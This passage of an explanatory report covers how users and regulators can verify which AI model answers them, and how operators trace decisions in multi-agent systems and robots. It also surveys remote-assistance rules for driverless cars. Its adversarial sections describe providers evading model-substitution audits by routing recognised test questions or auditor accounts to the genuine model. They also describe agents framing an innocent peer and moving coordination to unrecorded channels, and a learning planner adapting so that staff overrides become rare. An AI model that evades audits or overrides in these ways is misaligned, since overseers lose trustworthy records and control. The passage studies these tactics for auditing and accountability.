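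Hidden instructions are a larger problem because they are common. Wang and colleagues compared the number of tokens in their messages with the number that 75 OpenRouter endpoints reported. They found that 44 per cent of the endpoints departed from the model's official format, in some cases because of added instructions. Bills can also reveal added text. Parikh asked several models for the date and was billed for 12 input tokens on GPT-4o and 1,247 on Grok 4.7. The surplus stayed the same whatever he asked, so somebody was adding a fixed block of text. He could not read it or tell whether xAI or OpenRouter had added it.

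Wang and colleagues measured how often this leads to false accusations by running five models with and without added instructions. Every accusation was false because the weights never changed.

| Test | False alarms in 15 trials |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 10 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 8 |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 |

In three of the five models, an instruction consisting of a single blank space was enough to set off the Gao test.

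The AgentProv test distinguishes models by their actions and ignores the wording of their replies. It offers a model several tools that do the same job, for example three calendar programs from different suppliers, and asks it to schedule a meeting. The auditor records which tool the model picks on 20 such tasks, each repeated 50 times. Models acquire these preferences in training, and an instruction to be polite to customers rarely changes them. The test told apart all 630 pairs of models in the main experiment. It suits software agents because some services return only the agent's action, with no text to analyse.

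The test is much worse at detecting partial substitution. When GPT-4o mini stood in for GPT-4o, the test detected it if GPT-4o handled no more than 40 per cent of requests, but not at 50 per cent. With GPT-5.4 and its smaller version, the substitution went undetected when GPT-5.4 handled only 40 per cent. The team sees this as a limit on what a dishonest provider can gain, but a provider that could answer half its requests with a cheaper model and still pass would gain a lot.

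*API-TAIL* allows for honest variation by adjusting for any shift that affects the whole batch, then setting its threshold high enough to pass the genuine model under 16 to 19 configurations. It kept false alarms below 7 per cent on all 26 ordinary honest endpoints in the study. But tolerating honest variation makes a test less sensitive. After the team recalibrated the Gao and Zhu tests to the same range of configurations, neither detected any of the 10 per cent substitutions in the comparison.

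Even the developer's own service may not be a reliable reference. Mistral's own endpoint was one of the four that failed Parikh's audit. Its answers were closer to those of a later release than to those of Mistral Small 3.2, the model it advertised. The closest match changed from one run to the next, and Parikh leaves the case unresolved. An auditor who used that service as the trusted copy might accuse every other host of substituting a different model.

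### Models without a trusted copy

All of these comparisons need a genuine reference. Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open model such as Llama or Gemma as the reference. Companies like OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the weights of their main models, so the only reference is the company's own service.

Users can check a reseller by comparing its model's replies with those of the same model bought directly from the developer. Wang and colleagues did this for nine OpenAI models sold through OpenRouter, and all nine matched. The same method cannot show whether OpenAI itself is sending paying customers to a smaller model, because both sets of replies would come from OpenAI. A customer could compare replies saved in January with replies from June to see whether something had changed, but she would not learn whether the company had changed the weights, the instructions or the routing,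 or whether January's model had been the advertised one.

People who use only a chat window have even more difficulty finding out which model answers them. The tests need hundreds of separate requests under fixed settings, but a chat service may add its own instructions and choose a model separately for each message. If a router sends easy questions to a small model, a test made of easy questions would measure only that model.

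### A provider that adapts

Cai and colleagues tried to defeat the tests available in early 2025 and mostly succeeded. Software trained to recognise models by their writing style did no better than chance at telling models from their quantized copies. When a fifth of the replies came from a quantized copy, the Gao test raised an alarm about as often as it would have by chance. Standard exams were little use because the quantized models scored almost the same as the originals.

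Even the strictest-sounding check, looking for identical replies with the randomness turned off, failed. With this setting, a model should give the same reply to the same question every time. The team put 100 questions to their own copies of two models and to several commercial services running the same models, and the replies never matched exactly. Chips and software differ slightly in how they round numbers, and one changed word early in a reply alters everything after it.

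Some services also return the probability the model gave to each token. These probabilities are much more sensitive to a change in the weights than the text is, and Cai and colleagues consider them the best evidence that software alone can provide. But they also vary between types of hardware, and a provider can stop supplying them.

A provider can evade detection most effectively by recognising the test. It can keep a list of known test questions, send those to the genuine model and send everything else to the cheaper one. Auditors can respond with fresh questions that look like ordinary traffic, as Zhu and colleagues do. When Wang and colleagues trained a small model to imitate a larger one's choice of tools, it passed on tasks it had been trained on and failed on new ones. Neither result covers a provider that identifies an auditor, for instance from the account or the pattern of requests,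 and gives that customer the genuine model. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tried their test against an opponent who knows how it works.

Cai and colleagues concluded that no software-only method was both widely usable and reliable against a determined provider. Later tests have weakened one part of their case, because *API-TAIL* can often detect a substitution rate of 10 per cent with 200 requests. The rest of their case still holds, because a statistical test covers only the replies the provider chose to give the tester. The tests remain useful against careless or lazy substitution, such as the endpoint that served Gemma as Llama. They cost a few dollars at most, and a provider has to send some genuine replies to evade them.

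### A signed statement from the chip

A provider can also support its claim about which model is answering with attestation, a signed statement from a chip about which software it has loaded. Attestation relies on a protected area of the processor that the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. Nvidia has built such protection into its recent data-centre chips.

1. When the chip is made, the manufacturer puts a secret signing key inside it and publishes a certificate for the matching public key.
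2. When the server starts, the chip computes a hash of the software and the model's weights. A hash is a short code that changes completely if a single digit of the original changes.
3. The robot sends the server a random number, so that the server cannot reply with an old statement.
4. The chip signs a message containing the random number, the hashes and a fresh encryption key.
5. The robot checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and the hashes against a published list.
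6. If everything matches, the robot encrypts the guest's request with the new key, so that only the protected area can read it.

A developer could publish the hash of a closed model without publishing the model, and any customer could then check, without a trusted copy, that a reseller had loaded the same file. The developer's own customers could at least check that today's file is the one that an outside evaluator tested last month. But someone who has examined the software and the weights must vouch for the list of hashes, because a hash alone doesn't show what they are.

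The protection slows the server modestly. Cai and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one Nvidia chip with and without it. With 64 requests at once, the server produced 943 tokens a second with the protection and 971 without it, a loss of about 3 per cent. A lone user waited 71 milliseconds for the first token instead of 65. Cai and colleagues think the main obstacle is persuading providers to adopt the protection, because customers cannot turn on attestation themselves.

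Apple has used this approach at scale in Private Cloud Compute, announced in June 2024, which handles requests too demanding for the model on a customer's phone. According to Apple, the phone encrypts a request only for servers that can prove they are running software listed in a public log, and Apple publishes that software for researchers to inspect. If a server's software were secretly altered, it would not be in the log, and the phone would not send that server anything.

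Apple built the system mainly to protect privacy, but customers still have to place considerable trust in Apple because it designs the chips, writes the software and runs the service. The guarantee also covers only Apple's own system. If Siri passes a question to ChatGPT, users cannot tell from Apple's log which model OpenAI uses to answer it.

Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from the protected areas of trusted hardware, for example by measuring tiny differences in timing or by tapping the connection between processor and memory. The second method needs physical access to the machine, which a dishonest provider has. Anyone who extracts a signing key can forge attestations until the manufacturer withdraws the key. Accurate attestation can also mislead. If the approved software includes a function that forwards requests, the attestation could correctly show that the server had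 loaded the genuine model even though the guest's question was sent elsewhere, so someone has to read the software to rule this out.

### Proof by mathematics

A cryptographic proof of inference removes the need to trust the chip. The provider publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the weights without revealing them. It then runs the model and produces a proof that the reply follows from those weights and the user's request. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights. A provider that used another model could not in practice construct a proof that passes.

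The difficulty is that these proofs take a lot of computing. Gao and colleagues cite a system from 2022 that needed 41 minutes to prove one prediction by an image-recognition model with 68 million parameters. By 2024, methods had improved so much that a system called zkLLM could prove a run of a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. But a chat user expects the first word within a second, and the largest commercial models are many times bigger. In 2025, Cai and colleagues still called the overhead substantial.

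A provider might therefore prove only a random sample of replies. Suppose it first had to commit to every reply, and a customer then picked 50 of them at random for proof. A provider that had used a different model for a tenth of the replies would escape detection with probability 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent. If the sample covered all customers, the provider could not serve the tester honestly and cheat everyone else. At 15 minutes each, the 50 proofs would take about 12 hours, which would be tolerable for an audit, though the provider would still have to agree to it.

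### What a proven model leaves unanswered

Even if the hotel guest's phone could prove which model refused her a room at 10:40 and that the model had run correctly, she would not know why that model was chosen to answer her. A router might have picked it because somebody at Microsoft or the hotel preferred a cheaper one.

The model's instructions also have to be verified separately from its weights. xAI blamed Grok's antisemitic posts on code outside the model, so a proof covering only the weights would have shown nothing wrong. A provider could include the instructions in what the chip measures. The guest's phone could then confirm that the hotel's page of rules had not changed since yesterday, but she could not learn from a hash what the rules said or who wrote them.

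The inputs are the hardest to prove. In the version of the hotel run by several agents, the refusal resulted from a room list that was 25 minutes old. Even if every agent had run the advertised model, with attested software and a valid proof for each reply, the guest would still have been turned away while a clean room was available. A chip can certify that the list showed "none ready" when the model read it, but it can't check whether room 412 was ready.

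## What causal tests and records show to someone with inside access

An engineer who works for a robot's operator can change one component, keep the others the same and rerun the whole system. She needs a testable definition of a decision-maker before this experiment can show her where a decision is made. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

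A firm that sets prices to make a profit is an agent in this sense, because it would change its prices if it learned that its customers cared more about price. A rock blocking a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

The definition gives less obvious answers for machines. Suppose somebody rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat will still switch it on whenever the room gets cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. A policy that stops changing after training is generally not an agent either, while the training process that produced it is. A robot running such a policy can therefore choose all its movements without being an agent by this definition. This makes the definition better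 for finding where a policy was set than where a particular choice was made.

### A mouse, some ice and a causal graph

The paper's simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the ground is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose only 75 per cent of the time. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90 per cent, and otherwise on the left. Its chances of getting the cheese are:

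going right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70
going left: 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30

If the experimenter starts putting the cheese on the left 90 per cent of the time, the two figures change places, and a mouse that has learned of the change will go left.

A causal graph shows such a situation as a set of variables, with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. Here the mouse's choice affects its position, and its position affects whether it gets the cheese. Kenton and colleagues pair each of these variables with a mechanism variable, which represents the rule that determines its value. The mechanism for the mouse's position is how slippery the ice is, and the mechanism for its choice is its policy. An arrow from the cheese's mechanism to the mouse's policy means that moving the cheese changes how the mouse chooses.

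Intervening on a variable means setting it from outside. An experimenter who picks up the mouse once and puts it on the left has intervened on its position, but the mouse had no chance to adapt. If she moves the cheese for every trial from now on, she has intervened on a mechanism. Only this kind of intervention can reveal an agent, because it lets the mouse learn from repeated trials.

The paper's first algorithm draws the graph from experiments:

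1. Pick two variables, hold all the others fixed and change one of the pair. If the other changes, draw an arrow to it.
2. Repeat this for every pair, in both directions.
3. For each arrow from some variable's mechanism to a policy, remove that variable's effects on everything else and see whether the policy still responds. The mouse still responds to the cheese, because the cheese is valuable in itself. It stops responding to the ice once its position no longer affects whether it eats.
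4. Remove the effects of the mouse's own choice. If its choice no longer moves it, it has no reason to adapt to the cheese, and the response should disappear.

An arrow that passes the last two checks is labeled "terminal". It runs from the mechanism of a goal to the mechanism of a decision. The second algorithm then identifies the agents in the graph by assigning decisions and goals that terminal arrows connect to the same agent.

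### A delivery robot and its server

The same idea applies to a hypothetical delivery robot that takes bread from a bakery to an office. The riverside path takes 12 minutes and the main road takes 15, so the robot normally goes by the river. Both the robot and its server have software that can learn from past trips, and an engineer wants to know which one decides the route.

She imposes a speed limit on the riverside path that makes the trip take 25 minutes, and keeps it in place for several weeks so that the software has time to learn. She starts with a control run in which neither component can learn, since a fixed policy may already include a rule such as "leave the path if progress is slow", which would change the route without any learning. If the route doesn't change in the control run, she lets only the server learn. Then she resets both and lets only the robot learn.

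| Only the server learns | Only the robot learns | What this says about who decides the route |
|---|---|---|
| Route changes | No change | The server decides, and the robot follows its plan or its ratings |
| No change | Route changes | The robot decides, and can learn to depart from the server's plan |
| Route changes | Route changes | Either can change the route, so there may be two decision-makers or one shared policy |
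| No change | No change | Neither decides alone, or something outside the experiment sets the route |

If the route changes in both runs, the engineer still doesn't know which component determines the route when the two would choose different ones. She could find out by rewarding the server for speed and the robot for saving battery, on trips where the faster route uses more power.

The easiest result to misread is no change in either run. The robot and the server may have to adapt together, which she can check by letting both learn at once. Perhaps neither receives the trip times, so neither could detect that the path had become slower. Or the developer may retrain the planner every three months, in which case the experiment was too short and left out the retraining that does the adapting.

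The experiment can also give a clear result that leaves out part of the arrangement. Suppose the server rates each route and the robot takes the one with the highest rating. Kenton and colleagues' algorithms find two agents in a similar design, called actor-critic. The critic, like the server, adapts to changes in the world to keep its ratings accurate, while the actor, like the robot, adapts only to the ratings. In the delivery experiment, the route would change only when the server learned, although the robot made each moment-to-moment choice. A coarser graph without the ratings would show a single agent, and Kenton and colleagues treat both graphs as accurate.

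The paper also covers a learning system whose choices a person can override. Such a system will generally do better if its policy takes the overrides into account. If staff keep cancelling riverside trips, a learning planner may stop proposing them, leaving the staff little to cancel. Few overrides can therefore mean either that the staff have little influence or that the planner has already adapted to them.

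### The limits of the experiment

The paper proves that its algorithms find the right agents under five assumptions. Each agent's decisions must lead to a goal of its own. Every agent must choose the best available policy after any change. When two policies are equally good, the agent must always pick the same one. Only decisions may adapt in this purposeful way. The experimenter must be able to make each variable follow any rule she likes.

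Real software violates some of these assumptions. A planner that learns slowly might keep choosing the river for weeks after the road became faster, and the engineer would wrongly conclude that it did not decide. A robot and server from one company probably share a goal, such as delivering on time. In the paper's example of a person and a robot with a shared goal, the second algorithm wrongly merges them into one agent. The engineer's two runs could still show which component adapts.

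The choice of variables matters as much as the assumptions. If a graph omits the real decision, the algorithms may label that decision's direct effects as decisions. Suppose a dispatcher picks the routes and the server passes them on. An engineer who leaves the dispatcher out of her graph may conclude that the server decides. Leaving out the server can likewise make the robot look more independent than it is.

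Running the full procedure would also take many trials. Ten yes-or-no variables and ten mechanisms with two settings each give 380 ordered pairs to test, each under up to 2¹⁸ combinations of the other variables, for a total of up to about 100 million comparisons. More efficient methods exist, and the paper suggests using software simulations, where experiments are easier to run.

An outsider cannot run even the two-run version of the test. A pedestrian can block the riverside path with a bicycle and watch the robot go round it, but that only shows how the current policy reacts to an obstacle. She cannot stop the server from learning, change the trip times for weeks or reset the robot afterwards. Many companies have only partial inside access. If the bakery's robot uses a planner that another firm hosts, the bakery cannot hold that planner's policy fixed, because the other firm may update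 it during the test.

### Finding the step that failed

These experiments show how a system generally behaves, but if one loaf goes to the wrong office, the operator needs to know what happened on that trip. In a system of software agents, the cause may be anywhere in a long delegation chain.

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could find the decisive error in a failed task, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Their collection, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 systems of agents that had tried to answer practical questions. Three experts identified the decisive error in each failure. This took them 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per failure, and each was unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their own answers.

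The team then gave the logs to language models in three ways. One method showed the model the whole log at once. Another showed it one step at a time until the model reported a mistake. The third had the model repeatedly choose which half of the log contained the error. The best results were 53.5 per cent for naming the responsible agent and 14.2 per cent for naming the step. The step was hardest to find in the logs of Magentic-One, a hand-designed system, where the best method found it in fewer than one failure in ten. Using a small model, *Who Broke the System?* (2026) found that many such guesses missed the right step in these logs by more than 30 steps.

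Accuracy has improved a great deal since then. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has a model first map how later steps use the results of earlier ones. The model then lists suspicious steps, traces where each error came from and what it affected, and picks the step whose correction would have made the task succeed. In one example, the task was to count the films that appeared in two rankings. A web-browsing agent retrieved a correct table at step 12, an assistant overlooked the film *Demon Slayer* at step 16, and the system gave the wrong total at step 19. The method correctly identified step 16 as the source of the failure.

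The team compared its method with seven others on Who&When and on 300 text logs from a newer collection, Who&When Pro. The table gives the results with the language model GLM-5.2 alongside the original results.

| Method | Collection | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best results of Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Whole log at once, GLM-5.2 | Who&When | 62.5% | 17.9% |
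| DeFA, GLM-5.2 | Who&When | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Whole log at once, GLM-5.2 | Who&When Pro sample | 67.4% | 69.7% |
| DeFA, GLM-5.2 | Who&When Pro sample | 85.4% | 80.3% |

DeFA scored highest in this comparison at identifying both the agent and the step. A newer model that simply read the whole log was barely better at finding the step, so most of the gain came from a better method. DeFA still names the wrong step in almost half of the Who&When failures. Later methods include *CoLFA* (2026), which also aims to reduce the cost of analysing each failure.

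The much higher scores on Who&When Pro partly reflect easier cases. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the benchmark's makers put a single error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed. This makes the cause certain, but a planted error may be easier to spot than a natural one. The step scores also include single-agent systems, for which *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) reports that attribution is nearly saturated.

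Some failures have no decisive step. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) replayed 596 failures by agents that served simulated airline and retail customers. An action made success impossible in only 66 of them, about 11 per cent. In the rest, the agent gave up while it could still have succeeded, and by convention the point where it gave up was labelled as the decisive step. Always choosing the last step was therefore right 67 to 96 per cent of the time on their data. They recommend reporting how far a method beats this rule, and several published methods still clearly beat it on other collections.

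### Signed messages and graded causes

A company that might have to pay for a failure has a reason to dispute the log as well as the conclusion. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) describes a system that verifies the record before working out who caused what. Each agent signs every message it sends, lists the earlier messages that led to it, and states the message's intended effect, such as moving a robot arm. A recorder stores the messages with delivery receipts and regularly publishes a hash of all the messages in a period. The operator, its suppliers, the insurer and the regulator can keep copies of this hash, so none of them can later rewrite the record unnoticed.

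After an accident, the system follows the listed messages back from the outcome. It discards any command whose intended effect never happened. For those that remain, it looks for the smallest set of messages whose removal would have prevented the harm, sometimes with others held as they were, and gives each message in the set a grade:

grade = 1 ÷ (messages removed + messages held as they were)

An agent's grade is the highest that any of its messages receives. Before reporting a cause, Audita replays the incident without those messages to check that the harm would not have happened. The replay can be exact if the operator runs the models itself under fixed settings. A model hosted by another company may answer differently each time, so the operator needs many replays and gets only a statistical result.

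The grades need not add up to one, because they are not shares of the blame. If a planner sends a dangerous order and a dispatcher passes it on to a robot, removing either message would prevent the harm, so each agent gets a grade of 1, for a total of 2. Audita separately records that the dispatcher only relayed the order. It also reports what duties each agent had and whether the agent broke them, because an agent can contribute to an accident without doing anything wrong.

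In one test, the team planted faults in groups of agents that solved school mathematics problems together. The agents included three that solved the problem and one that combined their answers. Methods were scored by the distance between the grades they reported and the correct ones, so lower was better. A language model that read the log scored 0.589, the best competing method 0.223, and Audita 0.159 without seeing the right answers. In 138 of the 145 failures analysed, a solver made an error and the agent that combined the answers failed to stop it. A method that has to name one culprit usually misses this kind of joint cause.

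The second test used simulated factory accidents based on 42 public records of real ones. Audita made no errors. It blamed nobody in 300 accidents that were nobody's fault, while the language models always named someone, even though they could answer "NONE". When the team forged entries in an unsigned copy of the log, the forgeries made an innocent agent appear responsible in all 450 trials, but the signed record exposed every forgery.

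The perfect score is limited evidence of accuracy, because the correct answers used the same definition of responsibility that Audita calculates. All the physical accidents were simulated, and the team has not yet tried the system on real robots. On the ordinary logs of Who&When, which can't be replayed, a reduced version named the right agent 40.8 per cent of the time, slightly less often than the same language model did with the original methods. Most of Audita's advantage therefore comes from the signed record and the replays. The calculation's running time also doubles with each extra message that could be a cause. It took about a minute with 14 such messages, so 20 would take over an hour.

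### What the records need to contain

An ordinary chat transcript doesn't contain enough information for this kind of tracing. In *RecordRoute* (2026), each log entry gives the step's position, the agent that carried it out, the messages or tool results involved, and the type of record. An execution-chain log also has to link the steps, so that an investigator can follow a route from the map data through the planner to the robot's wheels. Du and Chen point out that standard logs lack the earlier messages that prompted each action, the action's intended effect, and the exact model and settings behind it, all of which their system needs. Adding this information takes little space. A signed message needed 393 bytes, and a complete incident 118 kilobytes.

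Each running copy of an agent also needs its own identifier in the log, linked to its model version, its instructions and whoever started it. Suppose the bakery's operator runs two copies of its route planner, and one still has last month's map. If both write to the log as "route planner", an investigator may find the bad route but be unable to tell which copy produced it or what other trips that copy planned. No common standard for these identifiers exists yet, and Reid and colleagues count agent identity standards among the missing infrastructure that controls depend on.

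When several companies are involved, each may keep its own log and have a reason to alter it. In 2007 Andreas Haeberlen, Petr Kuznetsov and Peter Druschel published PeerReview, a system that lets computers check one another's logs without a central recorder. Each log entry includes a hash of the previous entry, so changing an old entry changes every later hash. A computer signs its latest hash and sends it with each message, and the recipient keeps the signed hash.

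Suppose a traffic-data company tells the delivery robot at 10:12 that the riverside path is open. After an accident, the company changes its log entry from "open" to "closed." The robot's operator still holds the signed hash from 10:12, which no longer matches the log. If the company shows different logs to different customers, the customers can discover this by comparing the hashes they received.

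PeerReview also assigns other computers to act as witnesses. A witness takes a log, runs its own copy of the software on the recorded inputs and checks whether it gets the recorded outputs. This works only for software that always produces the same outputs from the same inputs, which hosted language models generally do not. The check detects departures from a program but not mistakes in the program itself. The hotel agents that turned away a paying guest would have passed it, since they all followed their instructions.

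Even a genuine record can mislead if an insider arranges events to incriminate someone else. Du and Chen simulated attackers who behaved well unless a particular innocent agent sent a routine message, in which case they caused an accident. The accident did depend on the message, and the log recorded it accurately. Audita gave the innocent agent a causal grade of 1 in all 600 trials but did not find it at fault, because the agent had broken none of its duties. Audita cannot trace influence that is never recorded. When the team moved 31 per cent of the agents' coordination to unrecorded channels, Audita missed some of the responsibility, though it did not blame anyone wrongly.

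### Two orders to turn back

Even a complete and accurate log may not identify a single cause. Suppose a robot is delivering medicine to a patient when two agents, one monitoring its battery and the other monitoring traffic, order it back to the depot at the same instant. The robot obeys any such order, so the medicine does not arrive. The operator has every message, with a valid signature and the correct time, and can replay the trip, but either order alone would have stopped the delivery.

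| What the operator changes in the replay | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Turns back |
| Removes the battery agent's order | Turns back |
| Removes the traffic agent's order | Turns back |
| Removes both orders | Delivers the medicine |

Either order would have been enough to produce this outcome, so it is overdetermined. The simple counterfactual test therefore wrongly identifies neither as a cause, as with the hotel's check-in rule and its door locks. If a method has to name one agent, the choice is arbitrary. Audita gives each agent a grade of one half, because the operator has to remove two messages to change the result.

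If a fault in the robot had blocked the traffic agent's order before it reached the motors, the battery agent would have been the only cause, but the messages in the log could have been the same. Du and Chen included a pair of cases like this in their factory tests. Every method that used only the messages gave the same answer for both cases, so it was wrong about one. A record of what each order physically did would distinguish the two cases, but it would not help the operator choose between the agents in the original case, where both orders took effect.

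The operator can still use the grade of one half to plan repairs, because it means that correcting one agent alone would not have saved the delivery. But it does not show whether either agent was at fault. The battery agent may have been right to recall a robot that was about to run out of power, while the traffic agent was relying on a road closure that had ended the day before. To judge fault, the operator needs a rule for how recent traffic data must be. Du and Chen kept the causes of their incidents the same and changed only such rules, and the verdict on who was at fault changed in about 70 per cent of cases.

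## What regulators can demand to see

The operator in that delivery example could replay the trip because it held the logs. A regulator usually starts without them and depends on what the law lets it demand. Lawmakers have three main tools. They can make a company report certain facts, have somebody examine the system, or bar certain people and firms from controlling it, whether or not anyone has misused that control.

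### California's rule for remote drivers

Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed Senate Bill 1246 on 30 September 2026, and most of it takes effect on 1 July 2028. From then on, a remote driver of an automated vehicle must be in the United States and hold a driving licence valid in California for that class of vehicle, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026).

Remote assistants who only advise fall outside the location rule. The law defines a remote driver as someone outside the driver's seat who steers, brakes, accelerates or shifts gear in real time when the automated system cannot continue, and it excludes remote driving from its definition of a remote assistant. These definitions apply only to the law's new chapter on operations, and the location rule is in a different chapter, but a court would probably reach the same answer because the state's Department of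 Motor Vehicles (DMV) already defines both jobs in similar words. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) explains that the DMV took its definitions from SAE's J3016 standard after the industry asked it to.

Legislators had considered a much wider rule. In June, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the bill would have required a Californian licence and presence in the United States for anyone who would "monitor, direct, provide input to, advise, supervise, or control" a commercial vehicle. The opening findings of the final law still state that people who give remote input must be in the country because of delay. But its rule binds only drivers, so Waymo's assistants in the Philippines can go on advising cars in California. If delay is the reason, the narrower rule makes more sense, since a car can usually wait for advice but not for an order to brake. The rule doesn't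 address critics' concern that overseas staff don't know the local traffic rules.

The two jobs are harder to tell apart in an emergency. If a commercial vehicle has no steering wheel or pedals, the new law requires that a remote assistant or driver be able to put it in neutral, move it as an emergency official directs, or turn it off. An assistant abroad who gets the car to move by giving it a path is still an assistant. If she used a joystick, she would be a driver and would have to be in the United States, even though the officer in the road might see no difference.

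A permit doesn't establish where the driving computer is, either. Under regulations the California DMV (2026) proposed in January, a vehicle is in autonomous mode when "remote and/or on-board" technology performs the driving task. On that wording, a car steered entirely by a distant computer would count as autonomous.

### Stops that companies report and advice that they don't

Companies do not have to tell California how often their assistants intervene. Under the new law, they must keep records of how fast their roadside crews arrive and how they respond to fleet-wide failures, emergencies, immobilised cars, obstructions, crashes and requests from emergency officials. The DMV receives these records every quarter and publishes summary figures for each manufacturer. It can decide what form of record is acceptable, so it may be able to ask for more detail about those events, which do not include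 ordinary requests for advice.

This fits the law's purpose. *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Advances, Putting Autonomous Vehicle Companies on the Hook*, from the office of the bill's author, Dave Cortese, presents the bill as an answer to cars that block fire engines or become stranded during a system failure. Lawmakers who want to clear a street need to know where the car is and who will fetch it more than they need to know whether an assistant's answer changed what the car did.

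The DMV's own regulations of April 2026 have the same gap. Companies testing cars used to report every disengagement, meaning each time the automated mode was switched off because of a fault or for safety. The DMV dropped these reports because, in its view, they mixed routine and precautionary interventions with dangerous failures and gave little insight into safety. The reports would not have counted advice anyway, since a car that receives advice stays in automated mode.

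Companies now report immobilisations instead. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a driverless car is immobilised if it stops in an active lane, cannot continue, and needs someone to retrieve it or to drive it in person or remotely. A few cases show what this definition leaves out.

| What happens | Does the company report an immobilisation? |
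|---|---|
| A car waits four minutes at a dark traffic light and crosses after an assistant confirms its choice | No, because nobody drove or retrieved it |
| A car blocks its lane until a roadside crew drives it away | Yes |
| A remote driver steers a stuck car to the kerb | Yes |
| A car passes a stopped school bus after an assistant wrongly answers "No" | No, because it was never stuck |

Each report must state how long the car was stopped and what efforts were made to move it before a person drove it. The DMV may therefore learn about advice that failed to free a car, but these reports will not tell it about advice that worked or advice that led a car to make a mistake.

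During the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, according to the Assembly's paper. The company's public account does not include this figure. Dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved, and one call stayed on hold for 53 minutes. Under the new definition, Waymo would have to report only the stops that ended with a person driving or fetching the car. If most of the stops ended when an assistant finally replied, most would go unreported, even though the centre's answer may have mattered most in those cases.

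The new law directly addresses that kind of failure. Companies must have enough staff to respond immediately to every call for support, and enough communications capacity for the largest number of remote sessions they expect at once. The exception is a wider telecommunications failure outside their control. Each company estimates that largest number itself, so a low estimate would leave it short of capacity when demand is unexpectedly high. GovBuddy's summary, printed above the law, still mentions a minimum of one remote worker for every three vehicles, but that ratio isn't in the enacted text.

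If a shared fault in software, communications, navigation or operations stops a substantial number of cars in one area, and this may create a hazard, the company must immediately tell local authorities where the affected cars are and what state they are in. An outage like the one in Wuhan would almost certainly qualify. The blackout is harder to classify, because a power cut is not a fault in the company's systems, though the backlog at its assistance centre might be. The company need not explain whether the cars lost their connection, received a bad update or obeyed a rule to stop, so the notice would be much more useful to the fire brigade than to anyone trying to find out where the decision was made.

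The penalties reflect the same priorities. A city can seek up to $5,000 for each failure to send a crew or give notice, and up to $10,000 for each vehicle that obstructs an emergency for more than 30 minutes after an official has asked for help. The chapter sets no such penalty for missing records.

Another weakness of reports is that the company writes them. The DMV withdrew Cruise's permit in 2023 after claims that Cruise had shown officials a video of its crash and paused it before the car dragged the pedestrian. According to Inside Global Tech, the 2026 rules let the DMV send a company a notice demanding information about traffic violations or risky behaviour. When the police report a violation, the DMV can also request video and the car's steering, braking and acceleration commands. The video and commands would have exposed the dragging. They would be less useful in the school bus case,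 because a command to accelerate looks the same whether the software decided by itself that the way was clear or an assistant told it so. The DMV would also have to ask for the messages between the car and the assistant.

### Proposals in Washington

At the federal level there have been many proposals but few binding rules. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that the seven companies Senator Markey questioned would not say how often their assistants intervene, which he called "a stunning lack of transparency". On 31 March 2026, Markey wrote to NHTSA asking it to investigate (Senator Markey's office, 2026). He also promised a bill that would set standards for where assistants work, how long messages may take and what qualifications assistants need, along with what his office called "robust reporting requirements". Of the federal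 proposals, this bill comes closest to requiring companies to disclose how often their assistants intervene.

His earlier AV Safety Data Act, of January 2026, would require companies to report miles travelled, injuries and unplanned stoppages. The stoppage reports might include some of the waits that California's definition leaves out, depending on how NHTSA defined a stoppage.

The BUILD America 250 Act, a large transport bill in the House of Representatives, includes a rule on remote staff for driverless trucks. FreightWaves' *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks a fed framework* reports that remote drivers and assistants "who actually perform the driving task" would need commercial licences and would have to be in the United States or one of its territories. If the bill's wording matches this account, the rule names assistants but would apply to one only if she did something that made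 her a driver, because under J3016 an assistant never performs the driving task. A House committee advanced the bill on 22 May by 62 votes to 2. Mondaq's *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework For Commercial Motor Vehicles* (2026) describes this committee vote, though its title suggests that the whole House had voted.

Another proposal, the draft SELF DRIVE Act, could weaken the states' position. It would create a national database of crash and mileage data and override state restrictions on automated vehicles, according to FreightWaves' *2026 AV bill a game changer for heavy trucking* (2026). State agencies could read the crash data but could no longer demand the same reports themselves.

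Federal officials have paid more attention to driverless cars obstructing emergency responders than to the advice those cars receive from remote staff. In July 2026 NHTSA wrote to developers about "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other responders. A House bill of 3 August would require a 24-hour emergency line and national standards for working with responders, but it is unlikely to progress in this Congress, according to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026). The Department of Transportation's strategy of 3 September creates no new duties. NHTSA's later plans, as listed on 19 November in Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026), cover tyres, recalls, driver-assistance modifications and optional cyan lamps to mark automated cars. None of these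 plans concerns remote assistance, and the lamps would not show pedestrians whether someone had just advised the car.

### What a European inspector can open

Inspection lets a regulator look at the system instead of the company's description of it. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chat apps, under the EU's AI Act.

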